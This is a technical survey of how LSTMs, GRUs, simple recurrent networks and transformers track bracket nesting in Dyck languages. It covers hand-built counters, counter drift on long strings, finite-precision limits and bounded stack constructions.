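# How recurrent networks and transformers track bracket nesting: counters, stacks and attention

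## Bracket languages, counters, stacks and the two kinds of network

A bracket language is a set of strings in which every open bracket has a matching close bracket and the pairs nest properly, so `([])` is correct and `([)]` is not. Computer scientists use these languages to study how machines handle nesting, because the strings contain very little else and the right answer is always clear. Program code and sentences that hold one clause inside another have the same structure, but it is mixed with vocabulary and meaning.

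Researchers have trained two families of neural network on such strings. A recurrent network reads one token (here, one bracket) at a time and updates a fixed-size vector of numbers, called its state, as it goes. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate vector for every token and updates each one using information from earlier tokens, through an operation called attention. Both can learn to predict brackets well. Whether they do it in the same way is harder to determine, partly because "the same way" can mean several things.

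### The Dyck languages

Dyck-1 is the language of correctly nested brackets of one type, and Dyck-k is the same with k types. One short grammar produces all of it:

$$S \to \varepsilon \;\mid\; S\,S \;\mid\; (_i\; S\; )_i \qquad 1 \le i \le k$$

A correct string is either empty (ε in the grammar), two correct strings side by side, or a correct string inside a matching pair of type i. Merrill's *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) recounts a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger that every context-free language can be produced by intersecting some Dyck-k with a simpler finite-state language and then replacing each symbol with a fixed string. Context-free languages include most programming-language syntax. A machine that cannot handle Dyck-k therefore has a general problem with hierarchy.

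Two quantities do most of the work. The depth after a token is the number of open brackets minus the number of close brackets so far. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed, and it fixes which close bracket may come next. Here are both for the string `([()])`:

| Token read | Depth | Unclosed brackets, oldest to newest | Close bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
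| `(` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `([` | `]` |
| `(` | 3 | `([(` | `)` |
| `)` | 2 | `([` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | none | none |

The last entry in the third column is always the top of the stack. In Dyck-2, an open bracket of either type can also come next at any point, and the string can end only when the depth is zero.

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) introduced Dyck-(k,m), the set of Dyck-k strings that never have more than m unclosed brackets at any point. The example above reaches depth 3, so it belongs to Dyck-(2,3) but not to Dyck-(2,2). The limit was motivated by human language, where people rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep, though words that depend on each other can be far apart even when the nesting is shallow.

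### What a counter can do and what takes a stack

The simplest machine in this field is the finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the next token, and no other memory. A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more integer counters. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) defines a simple version that can add one to a counter, subtract one, reset it or leave it unchanged, and can test only whether it is zero.

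A machine can recognize Dyck-1 with one counter. It adds one for `(` and subtracts one for `)`, so the counter equals the current nesting depth. The machine rejects the string if a `)` appears when the counter is at zero, or if the counter is above zero at the end.

With two bracket types, keeping one counter for round brackets and one for square is not enough to track nesting, because the counters record how many brackets of each type are open but not the order in which they opened. Both counters stand at one after either `([` or `[(`, yet the next closing bracket must be `]` in the first case and `)` in the second.

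A counter machine cannot encode the order of arbitrarily many open brackets in its counters. Weiss and colleagues show that counters fail for palindromes with a marked centre, and their argument also works here. After n tokens each counter lies between −n and n, so a machine with |Q| states and c counters can be in at most $|Q|(2n+1)^c$ configurations. But n open brackets of two types can come in $2^n$ orders, and each order needs a different sequence of close brackets. With ten states, two counters and twenty open brackets, there are at most 16,810 configurations for 1,048,576 orders. Two different orders must therefore end in the same configuration. The machine will treat every continuation of them alike, so on some continuation it will be wrong about one of them. Adding counters or states only raises the number of brackets at which this must happen. A stack solves the problem by keeping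 the open brackets in order. The machine puts each open bracket on top, removes the top one when a close bracket arrives, and checks that the types match.

The argument assumes real time, meaning one step per token. With unlimited steps between tokens, two counters have the full power of a Turing machine, because nothing limits how large their values can grow. The restriction is fair for a recurrent network, which updates once per token.

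A third kind of language helps to tell counting from stacking. The shuffle of several Dyck-1 languages, each with its own bracket type, contains every way of interleaving their strings while keeping the order within each. For example, `([)]` belongs to the shuffle of round and square brackets because each type balances on its own. This shuffle contains every Dyck-2 string, but `([)]` is not in Dyck-2. One counter per type is enough to recognise the shuffle, because the types don't constrain each other. A string is valid if no counter drops below zero and all of them end at zero.

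Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) brought shuffles into the study of neural networks in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*. They point out that the same string can require different predictions in Dyck-2 and in the shuffle. After `([`, Dyck-2 allows only `]` as a close bracket, while the shuffle allows both `]` and `)`. A network can therefore be trained on the same strings with different targets, and if it learns the shuffle but not Dyck-2, the number of bracket types cannot explain the failure. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) applies this method to transformers, with shuffles of up to eight types.

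### The recurrent network and the LSTM

The simple recurrent network, also known as the Elman network, has one equation:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector that stands for token t, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous token, and $h_t$ is the new state. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, which are the same for every token. The function tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The network has no other access to earlier tokens, so any information it uses about them must be in $h_{t-1}$.

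The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and three gates that control it:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot \tilde c_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}$$

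The function σ squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1, so each gate entry is a fraction, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old cell value to keep. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the proposed change $\tilde c_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell to pass to the state $h_t$.

The fifth line matters most for brackets. The simple network passes its entire state through tanh at every step, so no value in it can keep growing. The LSTM limits the size of what it adds to the cell, but not the running total. With $f_t$ and $i_t$ both at 1, a cell value can act as a counter, going up by one for each open bracket and down by one for each close bracket. Trained LSTMs do develop such counter units.

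### Attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer along with the form of attention that most later work uses. From the vector at each position i the network computes three others by matrix multiplication: a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. The output at position i is a weighted average of values:

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

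The dot product $\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$ scores how well the key at position j matches the query at position i. The fraction, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The sums stop at i because a mask hides all later positions, so that the network predicts the next token without access to it. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately, and the two operations together make one layer. Since a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the network also needs some code for each token's position.

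If all the scores are equal, the head (one such set of queries, keys and values) has uniform attention and outputs the plain average of everything visible. If one score is much larger than the rest, the head in effect copies the value of a single token. The two-layer construction of Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, uses both extremes to track nesting. It computes the depth with an average, then does a depth lookup, which is attention to the latest open bracket of equal depth. In the table above, the depth after the fourth token is 2, and the lookup finds the stack top, the `[` in second position, because it is the latest open bracket at depth 2.

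A recurrent network takes one step per token and has a fixed-size memory, while a transformer's memory grows with every token but its number of steps is fixed, at one per layer.

### Prediction as the test

Most experiments train a network on next-token prediction, in which it reads the beginning of a string and assigns a probability to each possible next token. No network can predict where a randomly generated string will open a new bracket, so a raw score would mostly measure luck. The usual measure is close-bracket accuracy, which is how often the network predicts the correct type of close bracket where one is due. This measure can still overstate a network's ability, because a network that remembers only the last token gets every `()` right. For this reason, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, score only pairs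 whose two brackets are at least ten positions apart.

Theorists ask for more than a high score. On the definition of Hewitt and colleagues, a network generates a language if there is some threshold ε above zero such that the strings in the language are exactly those in which every token gets a probability of at least ε, given the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \{\, w_{1:T} : f(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}) \ge \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t \,\}$$

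After `([`, a generator of Dyck-2 should give both open brackets and `]` probabilities above the threshold, and `)` a probability below it. The definition applies the threshold to each token because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as the string grows, whether or not the string is correct. To recognise a language, a network instead reads the complete string and answers yes or no. Suzgun and colleagues combined the two tasks. Their networks had to name the full set of permissible next tokens at every step, and a single wrong set counted as rejecting the string.

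The result can depend on the task. Suzgun and colleagues found in 2019 that none of their recurrent networks learned Dyck-2 under that strict test, yet an LSTM with four hidden units supplied the last close bracket of a Dyck-2 string with perfect accuracy. When only the last token is missing, exactly one bracket remains unclosed, so one counter per bracket type can identify it without a stack.

### Finite precision and bounded depth

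Finite precision means that each unit holds a fixed number of bits, whatever the length of the input. A recurrent network with d units of p bits each can then be in at most $2^{pd}$ different states, which makes it a finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks at finite precision can recognise exactly the languages that finite automata can.

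Without this restriction, a single unit with unlimited digits could hold an entire stack as a fraction, with each push adding a digit. Weiss and colleagues note that one classic construction of this sort exceeds the precision of a 32-bit number after roughly 15 pushes, and they doubt that training would find it. They use "finite precision" more loosely than Hewitt and colleagues do, though, since they let an LSTM's counters keep growing with the input. According to Merrill, for an input of length n, an idealised simple network has a constant number of bits of memory, an LSTM has on the order of log n bits, and a network with an external stack has on the order of n. For example, a counter that may reach 1,000 takes ten bits, while a list of 1,000 unclosed brackets of two types takes 1,000 bits.

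Under the strict definition, a recurrent network cannot recognize even Dyck-1, because the nesting depth has no upper limit. It can recognize Dyck-(k,m), because all that matters about the string so far is its list of unclosed brackets. That list has at most m entries, so there are only $1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^m$ possible lists. A finite automaton can therefore use each list as a state and move between states as it reads each token. Dyck-(2,3) needs 15 such states, plus one for strings that already contain an error.

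The number of possible lists of unclosed brackets is finite, but it can be too large for a network to have one hidden unit per list. Dyck-(20,10), on which Sharma and colleagues train their basic models, has more than ten trillion lists. Hewitt and colleagues use a number of hidden units proportional to m log k by storing the brackets separately instead of numbering the lists.

Transformers need precision for a different purpose, to tell positions apart. The construction by Yao and colleagues needs a number of bits that grows with log n, since with fewer bits a vector of fixed size cannot give every position its own code. However, its memory per token does not grow with the depth bound. This makes it hard to compare the "memory" of the two architectures directly, because a recurrent network's memory is measured in units, while a transformer's depends on its precision and the number of vectors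 it keeps.

Bounding the depth also affects what transformers learn. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), transformers trained from scratch solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size when depth was capped at 4. With unbounded depth, they solved both only up to length 64. The Dyck-1 result is the surprising one, because a transformer can in principle handle Dyck-1 at any length by counting brackets with uniform attention, though training is not guaranteed to find that solution.

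### Three senses of "the same"

Suppose an LSTM and a transformer have both read `([()` and both correctly predict `]`. In what sense might they represent the nesting alike?

They might contain the same information. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model that they train separately to read some quantity, such as depth, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the quantity is decodable. This is the weakest sense, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

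The two kinds of network might store that information in the same form or in different forms. For example, at a depth of 2, an LSTM could hold the depth in one counter unit with the value 2, and the unclosed brackets in stack slots, which are groups of units that each store the type of one bracket. The transformer of Yao and colleagues holds the depth as the cosine and sine of an angle, and has no stack slots. A probe could recover the depth from either network, although they store it differently.

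In the most demanding sense, the same steps compute the information and use it. Testing this requires changing activations as well as reading them. A quantity is causally used if changing it inside the network changes the output accordingly. Overwriting the LSTM's top stack slot with a round bracket should make it predict `)` instead of `]`. The transformer has no such slot, so the corresponding experiment is to block or redirect the attention from the current position to the `[`. In trained networks, information can be decodable without being causally used. Sharma and colleagues could decode depth from their transformers, but removing it from where they had decoded it barely affected the predictions.

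There are three views of how these networks track nesting. One is that recurrent networks store it. They cannot look back at earlier tokens, so after `([(` the state must already contain all three brackets in order, or the network will fail later. Another is that attention recomputes nesting. Each position works out its depth from the visible tokens and then finds the open bracket it needs, and nothing like a stack passes from one token to the next. These two views are compatible, and together they support the claim that the architectures differ. The opposing view is that both arrive at the same state, because any network that predicts brackets correctly must distinguish strings that require different continuations, whatever its method. This view is harder to apply to a transformer because it is unclear where to look for the state. The vector at the third position of `([(` needs to provide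 only the top of the stack, since later positions can still attend to the two earlier brackets.

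## How LSTMs count brackets

The claim that recurrent networks store nesting is easiest to examine on Dyck-1, where the network only has to store one number, the depth. An LSTM can hold that number in a single cell value, using only a handful of weights. LSTMs trained on examples usually come so close to this solution that a plot of one cell value runs almost parallel to a plot of the depth. They seldom reach it exactly, and much of the disagreement about LSTM counters is about how much that matters.

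### A counter built by hand

Weiss and colleagues gave the general recipe in 2018. To apply it to Dyck-1, take an LSTM with one hidden unit, and let the input $x_t$ be (1, 0) for `(` and (0, 1) for `)`. Set every weight to zero except these:

$$b^f = b^i = b^o = B, \qquad W^c = (B,\; -B)$$

B is any large number. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, chose 127 for a similar network. All three gates now equal σ(B), which is 1 for practical purposes, whatever the token. The candidate $\tilde c_t$ is tanh(B), or 1, for an open bracket and tanh(−B), or −1, for a close bracket. The cell update becomes

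$$c_t = 1\cdot c_{t-1} + 1\cdot \tilde c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1$$

and, since the cell starts at zero, its value is always the depth. The unit's output is $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$, which is 0 when the depth is zero and at least 0.76 when it is not. A final layer that computes $\sigma(100\,h_t - 38)$ therefore gives almost 0 when no close bracket may come next and almost 1 when one may. Here is the network on `(()())`:

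| Token read | Candidate | Cell value | Output | Close bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | +1 | 1 | 0.76 | yes |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 0.96 | yes |
| `)` | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | yes |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 0.96 | yes |
| `)` | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | yes |
| `)` | −1 | 0 | 0 | no |

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, σ(18) and tanh(10) both round to exactly 1, so the count doesn't have to shrink a little at each step, even though σ mathematically never reaches 1. A gate is called saturated when its input is so large that small changes to the input no longer affect the gate's value. With saturated gates, the counter makes no error until the depth passes about 16.8 million, where 32-bit numbers can no longer represent every integer.

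The same gates provide the other operations of a counter machine. The count stays the same when the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, and it resets when both are at 0. In a shuffle of several Dyck-1 languages, the unit for each bracket type sets its input gate to 0 when a bracket of another type arrives.

However, one unit is not enough to recognise Dyck-1 among all strings. On the incorrect string `)(`, the cell goes to −1 and back to 0, the same final value as for `()`. A recogniser needs another unit that switches on when the count first falls below zero and then stays on. Experiments that use only correct strings do not test for this.

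### Why a GRU cannot do the same

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simplified relative of the LSTM that has no separate cell. It computes a proposal $\tilde h_t$, which passes through tanh and so lies between −1 and 1, and then mixes it with the old state:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\odot \tilde h_t$$

The GRU's gate $z_t$ is a fraction, so each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the proposal. Because the state starts at zero and every proposal is between −1 and 1, the state always stays in that range. In the LSTM, the forget gate and the input gate are independent and can both be 1, which makes addition possible. In the GRU, the two weights must add up to 1, so the network can put something new into the state only by shrinking what is already there. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM also loses its one-unit counter if its input and forget gates are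 tied in this way.

A GRU could still be set up to count in small steps inside the range. Suppose z is always 0.9 and the proposal is 1 for an open bracket and −1 for a close bracket. Five open brackets take the state to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.34 and 0.41, with the steps shrinking as the state gets closer to 1. The first close bracket then takes the state down to 0.27, which undoes more than two of the opening steps, and the state drops below zero at the fourth close bracket when it should reach zero at the fifth. A trained GRU can do better by varying its gates, but they have to take precise intermediate values that depend on the current count, whereas an LSTM's gates only have to be at their limits.

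Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU could also count open brackets by dividing its state by a fixed number at each one, but it cannot multiply the value back up, so counting down would take a second counter. In any case, *On the Computational Power of RNNs* proves that GRUs at finite precision, like simple networks, are exactly as powerful as finite automata.

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, which amount to n open brackets followed by n close brackets. The training examples had n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, but the GRU began to accept strings with one b too many once n passed 38, well within its training range. On 1,000 test strings, many of them off by only a few symbols, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

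Simple recurrent networks with tanh have the same problem as the GRU, because tanh bounds their whole state at every step. Replacing tanh with ReLU, max(0, x), removes the upper bound, so the network can count. However, these networks are hard to train because their values often grow without limit.

### How simple networks counted before

Despite the bound, simple networks learned to count to modest depths in the 1990s. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained twenty networks with two hidden units each on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 11. The networks counted by swinging the values of both units back and forth, whereas Wiles and Elman had expected to find a unit whose value rose with each a.

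The explanation involves fixed points. A fixed point is a value that the network's update maps to itself, so a unit that sits exactly on it stays there. If the unit has a negative connection to itself, a value slightly above the fixed point lands slightly below it at the next step, then above it again. Write d for the distance from the fixed point. Near the fixed point each update multiplies d by roughly the same negative number, −r, so after n a's

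$$d_n \approx d_0\,(-r)^n$$

When r is less than 1, the first unit's swings get smaller with every a. Once the b's begin, the first unit becomes inactive and the second unit's swings get larger. If they grow at the same rate as the first unit's swings shrank, they return to the original size after n b's, and the output layer can then signal the end of the string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

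The count is therefore stored as the exponent of r. With r = 0.5, ten a's shrink the distance to about a thousandth of the original, and twenty shrink it to about a millionth. The depths crowd together near the fixed point, and even a tiny mismatch between shrinking and growing ruins the result. This fits how fragile the solutions were. After two million training inputs, four of the twenty networks had generalised to n = 12 and one to n = 18. After three million, none could go beyond n = 11, and many had lost the language altogether and only predicted a repeat of the last symbol. Wiles and Elman extended one network to n = 85 by adjusting its recurrent weights by hand, so the design could support much deeper counting than training found.

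Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman continued this work in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999). According to *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, their network processed a simple context-free language by counting up and down, and other simple networks also learned to copy and store counts. Suzgun and colleagues write that most of the earlier networks could not generalise far beyond their training strings, while Gers and Schmidhuber's LSTMs (2001) used their gates to learn two context-free languages and one context-sensitive one.

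Researchers comparing architectures can miss counting if they look only for a value that rises and falls with depth. The oscillating networks, for example, tracked the same quantity as an LSTM's counter unit but represented it differently.

### The experiments of 2019

The strings that Weiss and colleagues used go up once and come down once. A Dyck-1 string can change direction any number of times, which computer scientists call dynamic counting, and it was an open question whether LSTMs would learn it. Suzgun and colleagues set out to answer it in 2019 with networks small enough to inspect. They trained simple networks, GRUs and LSTMs with between three and eight hidden units on strings of 2 to 50 brackets, and then tested them on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 brackets. There were 10,000 training strings for each language, except for the shuffle of six types, which had 30,000. They repeated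 each experiment ten times. The table gives the median percentage of long test strings on which a network got every prediction right:

| Language | Hidden units | Simple network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 7.19% | 84.38% | 100% |
| Shuffle of 2 types | 4 | 2.75% | 93.12% | 99.35% |
| Shuffle of 6 types | 8 | 0.15% | 85.14% | 98.14% |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

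On Dyck-1, nine of the ten LSTMs made no mistakes on the long strings, and the tenth got one string wrong. The GRUs did nearly as well as the LSTMs on strings of up to 50 brackets but worse on longer ones, as expected if they had learned to count within a limited range. The simple networks made mistakes even on their training strings.

Under this all-or-nothing scoring, a single wrong prediction fails the whole string. If errors were independent, a network that got 99% of its predictions right would still fail on about half of all strings of 76 brackets, and one that got 92% right would pass about one string in 500. The LSTMs' score of 0.20% on Dyck-2 therefore means that they had not learned the rule, though their predictions were not necessarily random.

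The most informative comparison in the table is between Dyck-2 and the shuffle of two types, because only the targets differed. The LSTMs were nearly perfect on the shuffle, which requires keeping two separate counts, but scored nearly zero on Dyck-2, which requires remembering an order. They also failed on the training strings, with a median of 35.82%, so length was not the only problem. However, four units are very few for storing a stack, so we can infer little from this result about what a larger LSTM could do.

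To find out how the successful networks worked, Suzgun and colleagues plotted each network's cell values as it read a string. In an LSTM trained on the shuffle of six bracket types, six of the eight units each rose and fell with the depth of a different type. In some networks, a unit counted the length of the string instead, which the task did not require. The LSTMs trained on Dyck-2 also showed regular patterns, which Suzgun and colleagues interpreted as a complicated form of counting that did not solve the task.

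They also trained an LSTM with a single hidden unit on Dyck-1. It learned the language, and its cell value rose at each `(` and fell at each `)`, as in the hand-built network. Two hidden units were enough to learn the shuffle of two bracket types.

All of this evidence about mechanisms consists of plots. They show that depth can be decoded from single cell values, but not that the network uses those values to make its predictions. In a network with eight units, the predictions could in principle depend on some other combination of values, and ruling that out requires switching off single units to see which predictions fail. The one-unit network leaves little room for an alternative, because everything it carries over from earlier brackets has to pass through one cell value and the output computed from it. When that network gets long strings right, its predictions must depend on that unit.

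### Drift on long strings

A string of 100 brackets is short enough that a counter with a small error could still process it correctly, so success at this length does not establish how exact the learned counters are.

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, worked out what exactness requires in the simplest possible case, a single unit with no gates and no squashing function. It multiplies its old value by U and then adds a for an open bracket or b for a close bracket. To end at zero after `()`, it needs b = −Ua. To end at zero after both `(())` and `()()`, it also needs

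$$b - a = U\,(b - a)$$

The only workable solution is therefore U = 1, which gives b = −a. The unit must keep all of its old value, and its steps up and down must be equal in size. El-Naggar and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient. When they trained such units on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets, the weights got closer to meeting the conditions as the training strings got longer, but generally did not meet them.

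An LSTM counter with a constant forget gate f is a unit of this kind with U = f. If its steps are exactly +1 and −1 but f is slightly below 1, then after n open brackets and n close brackets the cell value is

$$c = -\frac{(1 - f^n)^2}{1 - f} \approx -n^2(1-f)$$

The error grows with the square of the depth, because a larger count loses more at each step. With f = 0.9999 and a string of 2,000 brackets, the counter ends about 91 below zero if the string climbs to depth 1,000 and comes back down, but only 0.9 below zero if it climbs to depth 10 and comes back a hundred times. A simpler error occurs when the counter's upward and downward steps differ in size. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that adds 0.99 and subtracts 0.98, which is off by one bracket after a hundred pairs.

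El-Naggar and her co-authors had already looked for such errors in trained networks, in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022). They repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with one-unit LSTMs, and all ten again did almost perfectly on strings of up to 100 brackets. When they tested 100 strings of 1,000 brackets, none of the LSTMs got any right. On average, the first mistake came at about the 917th bracket. For GRUs it came much earlier, at about the 472nd. One ReLU network out of ten got 4% of the long strings right, although ReLU networks were the least reliable on shorter strings. A ReLU unit has no gates to saturate, so training can occasionally reach nearly exact weights.

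The positions of the mistakes are consistent with a leaking counter. On strings of 500 open brackets followed by 500 close brackets, the LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the end, because the count reached zero too early. They did better on strings whose nesting depth rose and fell in smaller waves. GRUs failed soon after the close brackets began, where a large count makes their downward steps too big. The researchers found saturated gates in only a few of the LSTMs. Networks with lower validation loss made mistakes later in the string, but training for 100 epochs instead of 30 did not improve them further.

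Learned counters can also end up too high. This must have happened to Weiss and colleagues' LSTM beyond n = 256, because it rejected the correct string and accepted the one with an extra b.

Drift refutes the claim that these LSTMs learned to count without limit, which is how Suzgun and colleagues described their result, but not the claim that they count with a single value that rises and falls with depth. A cell value that falls 1% short still does this, and it still produces correct predictions on strings twice as long as those in training. Nor is 1,000 brackets the relevant test for every purpose, since program code and human sentences almost never nest hundreds deep.

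### What the rest of the network can read

There is a separate problem with the count, which exists even when the count is exact. The cell value itself can grow without limit, but the final layer never receives it. It receives $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$, multiplied by the output gate, and so do the gates at the next step. Here is what tanh does to a count that goes up in steps of one:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
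|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.99991 | 0.99999 |

The LSTM's output differs clearly between depths 0 and 1, but by less than 0.0001 between depths 5 and 6. From depth 10 on, it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. This does no harm for Dyck-1, where the network only has to distinguish zero from nonzero depth. It would matter in a language with a depth limit of 6, where the network has to distinguish depth 6 from depth 5 because no further bracket may open at depth 6. Researchers who probe the cell can also find a depth that a probe on the output would miss.

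A network can avoid this problem by taking smaller steps. With steps of 0.1, depths 5 and 6 give outputs of 0.46 and 0.54, which are easy to separate. But the input gate then needs an intermediate value, where any stray influence from the token or the state makes the steps unequal, whereas a saturated gate would barely change. Another remedy is to add peephole connections, which feed the cell's value directly to the gates. Weiss and colleagues note that these make it possible to compare counters reliably.

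In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is serious in practice. They trained LSTMs to label whole strings of up to 40 symbols as correct or incorrect, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They varied how closely the incorrect strings resembled correct ones. On strings of n a's, n b's and n c's, the LSTMs averaged 99.28% accuracy when the incorrect strings were random, but 74.35% when they were near misses, such as a string with one a too few and one b too many.

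They ran the same test on LSTMs whose recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values, training only the final layer. These networks averaged 93.14% when the negatives were random strings and 74.48% when they were near misses. A high score against random strings is therefore no evidence of counting. Against near misses, trained LSTMs did no better on average than those with random recurrent weights, although the best of ten runs reached 87.49%.

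On Dyck-1, Dave and colleagues plotted a cell value that moved steadily through a run of open brackets and then collapsed at a close bracket. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 plots, but the training differed in an important way. Suzgun and colleagues gave their networks a target after every bracket, so a network that lost count was penalized immediately, whereas Dave and colleagues gave one label per string. Most likely, LSTMs learn a working counter when training requires one at every step, and often learn something cruder when it does not.

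### Whether training can find exact weights

Training can miss exact weights even when they exist. Lan and colleagues tested this on strings of n a's followed by n b's. They built by hand an LSTM with three hidden units that is correct for every n, then trained networks of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings, on samples with n no greater than 21. The best trained network was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing.

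The exact and trained networks had practically the same loss on the training data, 0.358. Long strings were so rare in the sample that drift had almost no effect on the loss. L1 and L2 regularisation, the usual remedies for overfitting, made matters worse for the exact network because they penalise the large weights that saturate its gates. Under one L2 setting, the loss was about 37,200 near the exact network and about 42 near the trained one.

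Lan and colleagues then scored the networks by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. This measure penalises weights for complexity rather than size. The weight 127 takes few bits, while 0.02234 takes many because it has to be written as a long fraction. The exact network scored about 3,920 and the trained one about 5,880, where lower is better, and no network near the exact one scored better than it did.

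Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot minimise a number of bits because the score jumps instead of changing smoothly, so researchers have to search by trial and error. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, found small networks this way and proved that several of them are correct for inputs of any length.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that starts with an exact solution keeps it during further training. They used free-form recurrent networks, not LSTMs, so each unit could have its own activation function and connections. For Dyck-1 they started from an exact network that takes 113 bits to describe. A genetic search, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks, stayed at 113 bits under minimum description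 length, with a test loss within 0.1% of the best possible. Under L1 it ended at 753 bits with a loss 7.5% above the best possible, and under L2 at 1,140 bits and 10.7%. Gradient descent also moved away from the exact weights, with or without L1 or L2, and test performance got worse. Bad luck in the search therefore does not fully explain drift, since ordinary training can leave an exact counter even when it starts from one.

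Minimizing description length does not guarantee an exact network either. On Dyck-2, Abudy and colleagues started from an exact network of 579 bits, and the search replaced it with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2.0% above the best possible. The shorter network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data but was itself 252 bits shorter. If the 9-bit gap grew in proportion to the data, the training set would have to be nearly thirty times as large for the exact network to have the shorter total description.

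## How recurrent networks hold a bounded stack

With two or more bracket types, a recurrent network has to store the type of each unclosed bracket, and at finite precision it can do this only up to a limited depth. The number of units it needs for Dyck-(k,m) depends heavily on how it encodes these brackets. Hewitt and colleagues wrote out weights for a simple recurrent network and an LSTM whose states work as stacks, and proved that the number of units these networks need grows as slowly as possible.

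### One unit for every possible stack

The most direct method represents Dyck-(k,m) as a finite automaton instead of using a stack, with one state for each possible list of unclosed brackets. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* shows how to turn any finite automaton into a simple recurrent network. The network has one hidden unit for each pairing of an automaton state with a token. At any time, one unit is at 1 and the rest are at 0. Each new token adds 1 to every unit labelled with that token, and the active unit adds 1 to every unit that represents a legal move from the current state. Only one unit receives both. The network then subtracts 1 from every unit and sets negative values to 0, which leaves that unit at 1 and the others at 0.

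For Dyck-(2,3), with its 15 lists, one error state and four tokens, this takes 64 units. But the number of lists grows quickly, reaching 1,227,133,513 with 8 bracket types and a depth limit of 10. Hewitt and colleagues also consider a case closer to human language, with 100,000 types, about the size of a vocabulary, and a depth limit of 3. They estimate that this case would take around 10²⁰ units. Some general methods need fewer, but the best they knew of still needs on the order of $k^{m/2}$ units, or about 32 million in the same case.

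The design would also generalize poorly. The stacks `([(` and `[[(` both allow `)` next, but they have separate units with separate weights, so training on one stack would not improve the network's predictions for the other. The network would therefore fail on any stack missing from its training data.

### A simple network with two copies of the stack

The alternative is to store the brackets one by one, in m stack slots of k units each. In a slot that holds a bracket of type i, the i-th unit is 1 and the others are 0. In an empty slot, all units are 0.

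If the top of the stack is always in slot 1, an open bracket goes into slot 1 and moves everything else down one slot. A close bracket removes the item in slot 1 and moves everything else up one slot. Each shift is a single matrix multiplication, but a simple recurrent network applies the same matrix W to its state for every token, so W alone cannot perform both shifts.

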